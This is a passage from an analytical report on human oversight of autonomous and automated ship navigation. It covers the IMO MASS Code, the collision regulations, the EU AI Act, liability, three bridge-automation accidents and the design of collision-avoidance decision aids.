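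Article 94 also requires the flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction over the ship's master and officers, which becomes harder if they work in an office in another country. The Code addresses this by having the flag state, or an organisation it recognises, inspect the centre and certify it separately for each ship. This may not satisfy coastal states. During the committee's debate, one state insisted that the Code be consistent with the convention and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

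The other difficulty comes from the 1972 collision regulations. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means, to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. On a strict reading, only people have sight and hearing, so a ship with only software on watch has no look-out. A looser reading takes the full appraisal as the rule's purpose, which a camera serves well if it detects a dim light better than a tired officer does.

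A remote operator has a stronger claim than software to comply with Rule 5, because a person who watches live pictures and listens to sound from the ship is at least using sight and hearing. But a camera may have blind spots, and a microphone is of little use if the volume is too low. The Code permits a watch from shore and calls for the navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness", but it does not specify what cameras or microphones the ship needs or how well they must perform.

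The IMO also lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the ordinary rules for watchkeeping officers can apply there. One delegation objected that there was too little experience to decide this. The working group kept the clause, but each flag state can decline to use it.

Rule 2 is harder for software to follow. It does not excuse a vessel, or its owner, master or crew, for neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances of the case may require. It also allows a vessel to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A programmer can encode who gives way to whom and add many emergency manoeuvres. But "special circumstances" covers situations that the drafters of the rules did not foresee, and the programmer may not have foreseen them either. An officer who slows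 down because some faint lights might be fishing boats is taking the kind of precaution that Rule 2 covers.

One argument for allowing software to fulfil Rule 2 is that the rule requires precautions but doesn't specify that a human must take them. Software that slows the ship whenever its camera data is ambiguous might take more precautions than a confident officer. This argument seems right for hazards that the software's designers anticipated. For other hazards, the ship needs a person with enough information and time to notice that the situation is unusual, so compliance with Rule 2 depends on the same conditions as a useful override. The Code requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations and gives them no privilege over conventional ships, but it leaves the argument over these two rules to courts and later negotiations.

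### The European Union's AI Act

European law already imposes a binding duty of human oversight, but the duty barely applies to ships. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The MASS Code's clause on bias covers only bias in the software.

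Article 2 of the Act removes most of these duties for AI in products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's directive on marine equipment. The Act instead amends that directive to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. Article 14 may therefore influence future European standards for a ship's navigation system, but it does not by itself oblige the system's maker to provide an override. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic management but not shipping.

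### Room for a human who only advises

The Code allows a person to advise an autonomous ship, as long as a master above that person can take back control of the ship. Because gathering and analysing information are control actions, a ship's documents could give those tasks to a human and leave the decision to software. An observer who reports fishing boats to the navigation system would be an agent under the Code, and the clause on "input and direction" gives designers a reason to build a channel for such reports.

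A pilot's position on an autonomous ship is less certain. The Code lists pilots, ports and shore-based traffic services among the "third parties" that engage with the ship but are not involved in its operation. A crewless ship has no helmsman to receive the pilot's orders, so the pilot would have to speak to the remote operations centre and rely on someone there to act. The Code calls for reliable communication with third parties but gives no particular weight to a pilot's advice.

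Giving software the final say and reducing the master to an adviser would depart from the Code, because the master could no longer intervene when necessary and the override would no longer allow control to pass immediately. It is harder to judge a narrower design, in which software lets the master take the conn but refuses an order that would cause a collision. The master would still have an override in most situations, and the Code has no clause on whether the software may refuse.

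### When the master had the power but not the time

Suppose the software misjudges a crossing ship, and the master on shore receives an alert 15 seconds before the collision. The override works, but the ships collide while the master is still looking for the other ship on the display. Under the Code, the master was responsible for the ship's safe operation throughout. Other law determines whether the master is also liable, meaning that they must pay or face punishment.

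Compensation for collisions usually depends on fault. Under a 1910 convention that many maritime states have joined, the side at fault pays, and each side bears its own losses if the collision was accidental. A court would be unlikely to find a master negligent for failing to do something that no competent master could have done in 15 seconds. It might find an earlier fault, such as approving a route through crowded water or accepting too many ships at once. It might also blame the owner for sending out a ship with defective software. If nobody was careless and the collision arose from a case that the software's tests had missed, the owner of the other ship could have trouble proving fault.

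Strict liability, which makes an owner pay without proof of fault, would close this gap. Shipping already uses it for oil pollution. According to the IMO's report, the state that raised the law of the sea also wanted the preamble to stress the importance of liability, possibly including strict liability for more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

Apart from the money, a master can lose a licence or face prosecution. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for failures in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at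 Three Mile Island, which many accounts blamed on the operators. A control-room light had led them to think that a valve was closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

A remote master fits her description closely. The Code keeps the master responsible even after both links have failed, when only the software is making decisions. The software's makers are harder for the public to identify, and a prosecutor may find it easier to pursue one named person than a chain of suppliers.

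The reply is that somebody has to answer for a ship, and naming a master makes clear who. After a collision, the other ship's owner and the coastal state know whom to question, and the rule of one master at a time prevents two centres from each claiming that the other was in charge. Having to answer for the voyage also gives the master a reason to refuse a bad plan or a poorly equipped ship before it sails, a reason nobody would have if responsibility lay with "the system".

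Both arguments can be right, because having to explain what happened to a ship is different from deserving punishment for it. The reply is convincing on who must explain but much weaker on who deserves punishment, since naming a master on a document does not give that master time to act. Under the Code, the companies that develop, deploy or operate software should accept accountability for how it performs. This helps masters somewhat, as does the promise of "ample time", which gives a master grounds to argue that the ship's designers failed first. As long as the Code is voluntary, a court need not accept that argument.

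Under the Code, ships should keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct the software's decisions and store them for at least 30 days. After a collision, investigators who secure the logs in time could establish whether the alert reached the master 15 seconds or five minutes beforehand.

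## Three accidents in which the crew misjudged what was steering the ship

An override can also fail when the crew has time to use it but is mistaken about what is steering the ship. This happened on a cruise ship in 1995, an American destroyer in 2017 and a New Zealand survey ship in 2024. The steering worked on all three, and people on each bridge had the power to take control.

### *Royal Majesty*, 1995

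The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and tugs pulled the ship free a day later. The NTSB, in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

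An autopilot had steered the ship along a stored route almost the whole way, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable from the GPS antenna came loose. The cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. Dead reckoning doesn't account for sideways drift, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship off its route. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 33 hours.

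The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's programmers had not made the autopilot check for that mark, because they assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank positions or none at all. The receiver could have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one. Each device worked as its maker intended, and the fault was in how they were combined.

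#### Why the loud alarm stayed silent

The officers were counting on a louder alarm in the autopilot. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if it differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had switched from satellite data to dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed measurements. The ship drifted about half a mile in an average hour, several times the alarm's limit, but neither estimate included the drift, so the difference between them stayed close to zero.

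The officers had learned from experience to trust this alarm. In the ship's three years of service, the GPS signal had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes. The map on the radar screen then jumped about, the alarm usually sounded, and the officers switched the autopilot to a mode that held a course without GPS until the signal recovered. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, so they had no reason to suspect the GPS. The NTSB compared their habit to what the researchers Wiener and Curry had called "primary/backup inversion", in which people stop reading the main indicator (here, the small letters on the receiver) because they expect a backup to warn them.

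As a manual check, the master required the officer on watch to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. But the officer took that position from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the autopilot however far the ship had drifted. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found that their positions differed by about a mile. The difference should have been much larger by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate cross-checks.

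#### The last four hours

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 20:00. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the traffic lanes, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again took no action.

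At about 22:20 the ship swerved. The second officer switched to manual steering, and the override worked. The master ran to the bridge, saw on the radar that Nantucket was less than ten miles away, and ordered the rudder hard to starboard. The ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

Until the swerve, taking over would not by itself have saved the ship. The officers' instruments showed it within 200 metres of its route, so an officer at the wheel would probably have used the same false positions and steered much the same course. An override lets people step in when they think the machine is wrong, but these officers believed the ship was on course. The lookouts had an independent view, but they could only advise the second officer, who did not act on their reports.

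He had other ways to discover the error. The shallow-water alarm might have given him up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three. He had also set his radar to a range of six miles, too short to show the island.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had received three weeks of on-the-job training. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, much as Bainbridge had argued, and suggested automating the supervision as well.

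### USS *John S. McCain*, 2017

The destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, in *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), counted only five injured, all needing medical attention.

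Sailors were steering this ship by hand, not by autopilot, and could do so from any of five stations. Three of them mattered that morning: the helm on the bridge; the "lee helm" beside it, which could take over the engines; and aft steering, an emergency station near the stern.

The crew could also choose between steering modes. In computer-assisted manual mode, the steering computer handled orders from a wheel or a touch screen. In backup manual mode, orders from a wheel travelled through analogue circuits. This mode also let any station take control without the permission or acknowledgement of the station that had it. The captain ordered backup manual mode at 04:36.

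At about 05:20 he saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time. He told the lee helm to take the throttles and the helmsman to keep steering. The times below come mainly from the Singapore investigation.

| Time | What happened | Station steering the ship |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:20 | The transfer of the throttles begins, and steering moves with them by mistake | Helm, then lee helm |
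| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | Lee helm |
| Just after 05:22 | The captain orders 10 knots, but only the port engine slows | Lee helm |
| About 05:23 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering |
| 15 seconds later | The helmsman takes control back | Helm |
| Some 10 seconds after that | Aft steering takes control again, with the rudder 33 degrees to port | Aft steering |
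| Just before 05:24 | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer's port side | Aft steering |

The Diplomat (2017), drawing on the US Navy's report, counted five needless shifts of control in two minutes. Each time, the rudder moved to whatever angle the new station had set. The helmsman had been holding some starboard rudder against the current, so the first transfer probably removed that correction and let the ship start turning to port.

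The two throttles were normally linked, so that moving one moved both, but the transfer unlinked them and the lee helmsman did not notice. When he reduced speed on the touch screen, only the port engine slowed. The starboard engine kept pushing hard, which turned the ship further to port.

The accounts differ on why the rudder went 33 degrees to port. The Singapore investigators attributed it to the sailors aft testing the steering. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision* says the order was already set at the aft station, and that the sailor who took control there did not know this. In either case, the rudder swung the wrong way less than a minute before the collision.

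#### A steering failure that never happened

The helmsman's wheel had no effect for more than two minutes before he had control again for a few seconds. He concluded that the steering had failed, but the NTSB stressed in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that it was available throughout. Control had been at the next station, within arm's reach. Nobody on the bridge checked whether the failure was real or realised that the helmsman could simply take control back at his own wheel.

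The sailors aft took control because the bridge crew believed the steering had failed. This would have been a sensible response to a real failure, but the steering was working, so it added another person who could move the rudder without knowing what the others were doing. The Washington Examiner reported in *'30 seconds'* that, in the NTSB's view, the crew might still have avoided the tanker as late as 30 seconds before impact.

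The NTSB found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. One reason, according to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, is that the screens let sailors send steering and throttle control to different stations, whether deliberately or by accident. Mechanical levers might have made the throttle mismatch more obvious, because one would have stood ahead of the other, whereas the lee helmsman had to notice it on a screen.

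The NTSB found that the main cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, rather than the touch screens. The written instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. Several of the sailors handling the controls were on loan from a ship with a significantly different steering system, and even the most senior officer responsible for training standards did not properly understand the transfer procedure. The NTSB listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor, along with the crew's failure to follow emergency procedures, which required them to warn nearby ships.

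Backup manual mode closely resembles the override that the MASS Code describes. Sailors could use it from several places, it took effect immediately, and it bypassed the steering computer. But when one sailor took control, another lost it without having to acknowledge the change. The destroyer's accident shows why the Code's clause on knowing where control lies matters as much as how quickly a person can take control.

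Requiring the person at the other station to agree would prevent accidental transfers, but it could be fatal if that person were unconscious or the station had failed. It might be better to transfer control at once and make the change impossible to miss at both stations, for example with a loud tone and a light on the active wheel. The helmsman would then have had a reason to look at the station beside him before reporting a failure.

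### HMNZS *Manawanui*, 2024

The *Manawanui*, a survey and diving ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, was surveying a reef off the south coast of Samoa on 5 October 2024 with 75 people aboard. The survey area was box-shaped, and the wind blew at up to 25 knots, according to the timeline in the Otago Daily Times' *'Series of human errors' blamed for Manawanui sinking*.

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui tried to turn to starboard, but the ship kept heading towards land (Boating New Zealand, *HMNZS Manawanui Interim court of inquiry report*). It hit a Samoan reef at about 11 knots (Newstalk ZB, *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*). The ship sank the next day, and everyone aboard survived.

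HMNZS Manawanui's autopilot was still on when the crew tried to use the controls for the azimuth thrusters, swivelling propeller units that push a ship in different directions. The controls had no effect while the autopilot was on, so the crew concluded that the thruster controls had failed. In *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the New Zealand Defence Force said the direct cause was a series of human errors that left the autopilot on when the crew should have switched it off. The standard procedure for a thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control, but nobody did.

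The court of inquiry's final report confirmed this cause and added twelve contributing factors, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). The passages quoted in gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* describe gaps in key people's training and qualifications, missing instructions or procedures, and too little attention to the survey's risks. The commanding officer lacked the required endorsement for that ship.

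At Nagoya and on the *Manawanui*, the autopilot kept control when a person tried to steer. The pilot at Nagoya knew which mode his autopilot was in, but the crew of the *Manawanui* did not know that theirs was on.

Designers could make the autopilot switch off whenever someone moves the manual controls. That would probably have let the *Manawanui*'s crew turn away from the reef, but it would also risk the opposite mistake, in which someone knocks a lever and the crew go on believing that the autopilot is steering. It might be safer to leave the autopilot on and sound a distinctive alarm when someone moves a control that has no effect. The crew would still have to switch the autopilot off, but they would know why the ship had not turned.

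Three officers face a court martial. The charges include negligently causing a ship to be lost and negligently permitting a ship to be lost, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui*. The captain has denied the charges and faces up to two years in prison if convicted, according to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial*. The court of inquiry examined the navy's training and procedures as well as events on the bridge, but only people aboard are being prosecuted. Elish's argument about moral crumple zones applies in part. The crew were the nearest people available to blame, and others had left some of them poorly prepared, but they had a way to regain control and a procedure that should have led them to it.

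### What each crew did not know

Each crew failed the first part of the four-part test in a different way. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* knew that the autopilot was steering, and in which mode, but not that it was using estimated positions instead of satellite positions. The crew of the *John S. McCain* knew that people were steering but not from which station. The crew of the *Manawanui* thought they were steering manually when the autopilot was in control.

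On the two naval ships, the crew noticed that a control was not responding. An unresponsive wheel or lever can mean that the steering has broken, that another station has control, or that the autopilot does. Both crews assumed the steering had broken without ruling out the other two explanations, which they could have done quickly. A clear sign on each control that it was inactive would have addressed this mistake.

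Such a sign would not have helped the *Royal Majesty*, where nobody tried to steer until the last few minutes. Its officers lacked the fourth part of the test, a view independent of the machine. They had several apparent checks on the ship's position, including the alarm and the hourly plot, but all of them relied on the same faulty information. Comparing the two receivers, or taking the lookouts' reports seriously, would have given them a reason to use their override.

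These accidents do not show how often crews make such mistakes or how often human override fails, because investigators study ships that have hit something. An officer who notices an error, takes over and continues safely may leave no more than a line in the ship's log, so nobody knows how many such successes there are for each accident. A rare exception is the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers had repeatedly noticed bad GPS data and changed the autopilot's mode without harm. The NTSB learned of this only because the ship later ran aground.

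They also provide little evidence about whether people take over when they should not. On the cruise ship *Crown Princess* in 2006, an officer switched off the automatic steering because he thought the ship was turning too fast to port. He took the wheel without difficulty, but his attempt to correct the turn ended with the ship heeling to about 24 degrees and 298 people injured, according to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008).

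### Remedies and whether anyone adopted them

Two months after the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB issued five urgent recommendations to the US Coast Guard, industry bodies and the autopilot's maker. It asked them to warn ship operators about the accident and encourage operators to check their own bridge systems for similar weaknesses. The NTSB later closed all five as acceptably answered, which means that the recipients acted but does not show how many operators changed their equipment.

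The NTSB also wanted the cruise company to protect its cables and to make officers check a ship's position against landmarks, water depth and more than one electronic source. Common technical standards would take longer. At a 1996 NTSB forum, manufacturers said they sometimes had trouble matching equipment from different makers, and they wanted an independent authority to ensure that a whole bridge system remained sound as owners replaced its parts. An international working group sent the IMO a draft performance standard for integrated bridges in July 1996, and the NTSB expected the IMO to adopt it by about 1999.

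After the *John S. McCain* collision, the US Navy ordered its ships to broadcast their identity and position in busy waters. It also planned larger crews, more training in bridge teamwork and work schedules that allowed better sleep. The Singapore investigators made no recommendations because these and other changes were already under way. Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision* reports that the NTSB made seven recommendations, including one for permanent guidance to destroyers with the same bridge system.

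The Navy surveyed its crews and found that most wanted mechanical controls back, according to Naval Technology. In August 2019 officials announced that they would start replacing the touch-screen controls on destroyers in the summer of 2020, Professional Mariner reported. This was a plan, so it does not show how many ships now have the new controls. Mechanical throttles would make it easier to see and feel a mismatch between the engines, but a mechanical wheel can mislead as much as a screen if nothing on it shows whether it is connected to the rudder.

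According to Baird Maritime, the New Zealand navy had begun to carry out some of the inquiry's recommendations by the time it released the final report, and its chief said others would take longer. He described the underlying problem as a gap between "work as imagined and work as done". This gap remains if a checklist includes switching off the autopilot but the crew skip that step when they are worried about a reef.

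Some newer navigation aids display the manoeuvre the software is set to make next. This could help a crew notice that the ship is in the wrong steering mode before it reaches a hazard, because a crew expecting a turn would see a straight line ahead. It would have helped less on the *Royal Majesty*, where the screen already displayed the planned route correctly but put the ship in the wrong place on it.

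## Two collision-avoidance aids that show their options

A display that shows only the software's next manoeuvre helps an officer notice a bad choice, but she still has to work out a better one herself. Two newer systems also show her the alternatives. In a design by researchers in Delft and Wuhan, the software can steer the ship, and the officer may read, approve or replace its choice. In Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), made by the marine equipment company Wärtsilä, the software only advises and the officer steers.

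The Delft and Wuhan design addresses a weakness of ships that only have a switch between automatic and manual control. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* that an officer who dislikes the automatic manoeuvre on such a ship has to take over, analyse the traffic again and find a safe alternative alone while the other ships get closer. Their system keeps the software's analysis on the screen, so she can use it to choose her own manoeuvre.

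### Velocity obstacles

The screen shows a map of the changes of course and speed that the ship could make. Changes that would lead to a collision are red, and the rest are blank. The red region is based on a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities (speeds in particular directions) that would bring the ship too close to another ship at some point.

Huang, Chen and van Gelder (2019) give the formula in *Generalized velocity obstacle algorithm for preventing ship collisions at sea*. In simplified symbols, let p be the ship's position now, q(t) the other ship's position after time t, and D a disc whose radius is the smallest acceptable distance between them. If the ship takes up velocity v at once, its position after time t is p + vt. It is too close if that position falls inside the disc centred on the other ship:

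p + vt ∈ q(t) ⊕ D

The symbol ⊕ here means placing the disc's centre at q(t). Solving for v gives the velocities that cause a conflict at time t, and combining these for all future times gives the velocity obstacle:

VO = ⋃ [(q(t) ⊕ D) − p] / t, for all t > 0

If the other ship holds its course and speed, this region is a cone. Pedersen, Inoue and Tsugane (2002) describe an earlier display of this kind, in which the navigator looks at the tip of the arrow that represents her ship's velocity. If the tip lies inside a cone, the ship is heading for a collision, and she needs a course or speed that moves the tip outside every cone.

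Huang and colleagues chose velocity obstacles after comparing 14 types of collision-avoidance algorithm. Most of the others produce a single answer, which the officer can accept or reject but cannot easily improve. Velocity obstacles also let her test a manoeuvre of her own.

### A head-on encounter

Suppose two ships are meeting head-on, 3 nautical miles apart, each at 12 knots. They will collide in seven and a half minutes unless one of them turns. The officer on one ship wants to pass at least 0.5 miles from the other.

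If her ship turns instantly by an angle θ and the other ship does nothing, the direction in which the two ships approach each other swings by half that angle, because their speeds are equal. The passing distance in miles is therefore

3 sin(θ/2)

A passing distance of 0.5 miles requires sin(θ/2) to be 1/6, which means a turn of about 19°. With a turn of 15°, the ships will pass only 0.39 miles apart. That turn is in the red region of the map, so she can see that it is too small before she orders it.

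The map also shows her that slowing down alone won't prevent a collision, because the ships will still meet head-on. Slowing can also make a turn less effective. If she first halves her speed to 6 knots, she needs to turn about 29°, since a slower ship takes longer to move sideways out of the way. Waiting also means she has to turn further. At the original speed, she needs about 29° once the ships are 2 miles apart and 60° at 1 mile.

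Ordinary ship's radar can predict the result of a trial manoeuvre, but the officer has to think of the manoeuvre first. The map shows the whole range of manoeuvres at once.

#### Ships that turn slowly

A loaded cargo ship takes time to turn. As a rough illustration, suppose it holds its old course for a minute after the order and then turns all at once. By then the gap has shrunk to 2.6 miles, and a 20° turn, which had looked enough, gives a passing distance of only 0.45 miles.

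The generalised velocity obstacle allows for this delay by replacing p + vt with a prediction of how the ship will actually move:

position after time t ≈ s(t) + M(t)Δu

Here s(t) is where the ship would be without a new order, Δu is the change in the ordered course and speed, and M(t) describes how far such a change will have moved the ship by time t. M(t) is small at first because a heavy ship responds slowly. The red region then consists of unsafe orders, so the officer does not have to estimate the delay herself.

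Huang and colleagues compared the two methods in 12 simulated head-on encounters, starting between 5 and 16 ship lengths apart. The ordinary method failed to keep the required distance in six of them, and the generalised method never failed. One of those failures was a shortfall of just 0.3 millimetres for a model ship 1.255 metres long, so the count slightly exaggerates the difference. The generalised method also needed only one order each time, while the ordinary method needed up to eight. The longest starting distance was about 1.4 kilometres at full scale, so the advantage is probably smaller when officers act while the ships are still several miles apart.

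#### What the other ship does

Both methods need a forecast of the other ship's movements. The collision regulations require both ships in a head-on encounter to turn to starboard, which changes the result considerably. The passing distances below assume that the ships turn instantly when they are 3 miles apart.

| Officer's turn to starboard | Other ship holds its course | Other ship makes an equal turn to starboard |
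|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.26 miles | 0.52 miles |
| 15° | 0.39 miles | 0.78 miles |
| 20° | 0.52 miles | 1.03 miles |
| 30° | 0.78 miles | 1.50 miles |

If the other ship has agreed by radio to turn, an order of 15° may be reasonable even though a map that assumes a steady course marks it red. If the other ship instead turns to port by the same angle, both ships move sideways in the same direction and remain on a collision course. The software can forecast the other ship's movement more accurately if that ship transmits its planned track, but many ships will not, so the officer may know something important that the map leaves out.

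### Leaving the collision rules to the human

Without input from the officer, the Delft and Wuhan system steers towards its next waypoint if that is safe. If not, it keeps its present course and speed. If those are also unsafe, it looks for the smallest safe change, strongly preferring to change course rather than speed. It ignores the collision regulations. Huang and colleagues leave those to the officer because the regulations do not list every permitted action and experienced navigators interpret them differently.

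In one simulation, the ship was heading north at 10 knots and another was heading southwest across its path at the same speed. The first ship had to give way and should not have turned to port, but the software chose a port turn. When no human intervened, the ship made the forbidden turn and avoided the collision.

In a second run, a starboard turn entered as the human's choice replaced the port turn. The ship did not swing back, because once it was turning to starboard, a port turn was no longer the smallest safe change. The software used the human's order as the starting point for its next calculation, unlike the autopilot at Nagoya, which counteracted the pilot's commands.

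The software also sounds an alarm if the officer selects a manoeuvre in the red region, warning her that it is unsafe. The paper does not specify whether the ship would carry out the order if she insisted, which matters in cases like the 15° turn. She would still have a fully manual mode.

This division of work has a serious weakness. If the officer does not respond, the ship carries out the software's choice, so she has to notice any forbidden turn and replace it. The arrangement resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but without a stated countdown. Huang and colleagues accept that someone would have to monitor the system constantly, a task that Bainbridge argued people do badly.

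Designers should be able to build at least the simpler collision rules into the system. The 2019 version avoided port turns where it could. *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles* describes a navigation algorithm for uncrewed boats that follows the rules for crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters, and still avoids boats that break them. With the simpler rules built in, the officer could concentrate on cases where the rules are hard to interpret, and a moment's inattention would be less likely to produce an obviously forbidden turn. Under the MASS Code, the navigation system itself is also expected to follow the collision regulations, which the 2020 design's automatic mode does not do.

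#### How long the officer can wait

An officer who doubts the software's choice may want another minute to watch the other ship. In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Human-Machine Interaction in Ship Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Huang proposes a measure of how much room she has left to manoeuvre. It is the fraction of the ship's reachable velocities that would lead to a collision. At 0 every option is safe, and at 1 the ship can no longer avoid a collision by itself.

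The measure takes account of how ships are positioned relative to one another. In two of Huang's simulations, three ships were approaching, with the same closest distances and the same times to reach them in both. The measure was 0.61 when the ships came in an orderly line, because a manoeuvre that avoided the nearest ship also avoided the others, and 0.93 when they came from scattered directions.

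The officer can lose her options quickly. In another simulation, with a ship approaching from starboard, the measure rose from 0.22 at 254 seconds before the collision to 0.97 at 86 seconds. By then, the only safe options left were turns to port, which the measure counts as room to manoeuvre although the regulations generally discourage them in such an encounter. Huang advises acting before the measure reaches 1, but an officer who relied on that limit could run out of lawful options well before she ran out of safe ones. A second figure that counted only manoeuvres the rules permit would be more useful to her, at least in encounters where the software can identify them.

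#### What the simulations tested

The 2020 tests were computer simulations, and Huang and colleagues report no human participants. The tests show that the software can accept a replacement order and steer by it. The design is mainly meant to let an officer notice the forbidden turn, find a better manoeuvre on the map and enter it in time, but it remains uncertain whether an officer would do so.

The traffic was also easier to predict than it would be at sea. In the two-ship runs, the other vessel held its course. In a run with several ships, all of them had the system, chose their manoeuvres in a fixed order and shared their planned tracks.

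The simulated ship sometimes swung back and forth between two courses. The software uses an approximate model of the ship's motion, and each update shifts the edge of the red region slightly. An officer who chose a manoeuvre just outside that edge could find it marked red a few seconds later. Huang and colleagues found ways to reduce the swinging but not eliminate it, and they recommended further tests in ship simulators and with physical models.

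The thesis *Simulator Studies on the Effectiveness of a Collision Avoidance Display* tested two related displays and found that their main benefit was that navigators reacted sooner. Cadets did better with the displays in both simple and congested traffic, while experienced navigators improved mainly in congested traffic. This suggests that people can use a picture of the dangers to decide faster, but the benefit may differ between a navigator who is already steering and one who has to interrupt software that is steering for her.

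### Nineteen navigators and an advisory system

AIM proposes a change of course or speed and draws it on a screen. The ship continues as the officer has ordered if she ignores the advice. A function called "play ahead" shows her where the ships would be some minutes into a manoeuvre if the others kept their course and speed.

Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) tried AIM with 19 Swedish navigators for their study *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. Seven were final-year students on a master mariner's course, and the rest included ship's officers, pilots and teachers. Up to three took part at a time, each on a separate simulated bridge, and their ships met one another in the traffic.

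The study used three traffic scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with three ships, in good visibility and without wind or current. Participants sailed some scenarios with AIM and others without it, but never the same scenario both ways. The researchers set AIM to a passing distance of 0.5 miles and a warning time of 20 to 24 minutes before the closest approach. Afterwards they interviewed each group for about an hour and sorted the answers into themes.

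The participants used the advice mainly to check their own plans. They called AIM a "thought checker" and an "option generator", and one felt he had a "co-pilot". They particularly valued "play ahead", which helped them see how an encounter might develop, when they could return to their route and what they might do in an emergency. One participant preferred to leave the mathematics to the computer and use his own seamanship to decide.

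The participants also noted that AIM's advice accounted for dangers to their own ship but not for conflicts among the other ships, which might force one of those ships to turn. They all agreed that AIM lacked seamanship, which they understood partly as a sense of how one's actions affect everyone nearby.

Their worries about reliance were similar to Bainbridge's. Some thought navigators would take shortcuts and stop thinking for themselves, and that their skills would fade. Most argued that officers using such a system might need to know the collision regulations even better, because they would have to recognise bad advice. One warned that people find it easier to trust a screen than what they see outside. Several described AIM as a "black box" and wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. "Play ahead" shows what a manoeuvre would do, but van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' definition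 of automation transparency in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* also includes why the system is doing something.

Even so, most participants wanted to use AIM at sea. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that AIM makes navigation safer. None of them had a negative attitude towards automated advice at the start, the traffic was simple, and AIM's suggestions usually matched their plans. The findings come from interviews, so they do not establish whether people using AIM passed at safer distances or decided sooner.

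### Whether the advice anchors the officer's judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgement towards it. In the head-on encounter, an officer might have turned 35° without advice. If she first sees a recommendation of 20°, she may settle on 25° and still believe the decision was entirely her own. She would still command the ship, but with less of the independence that the fourth part of the test requires.

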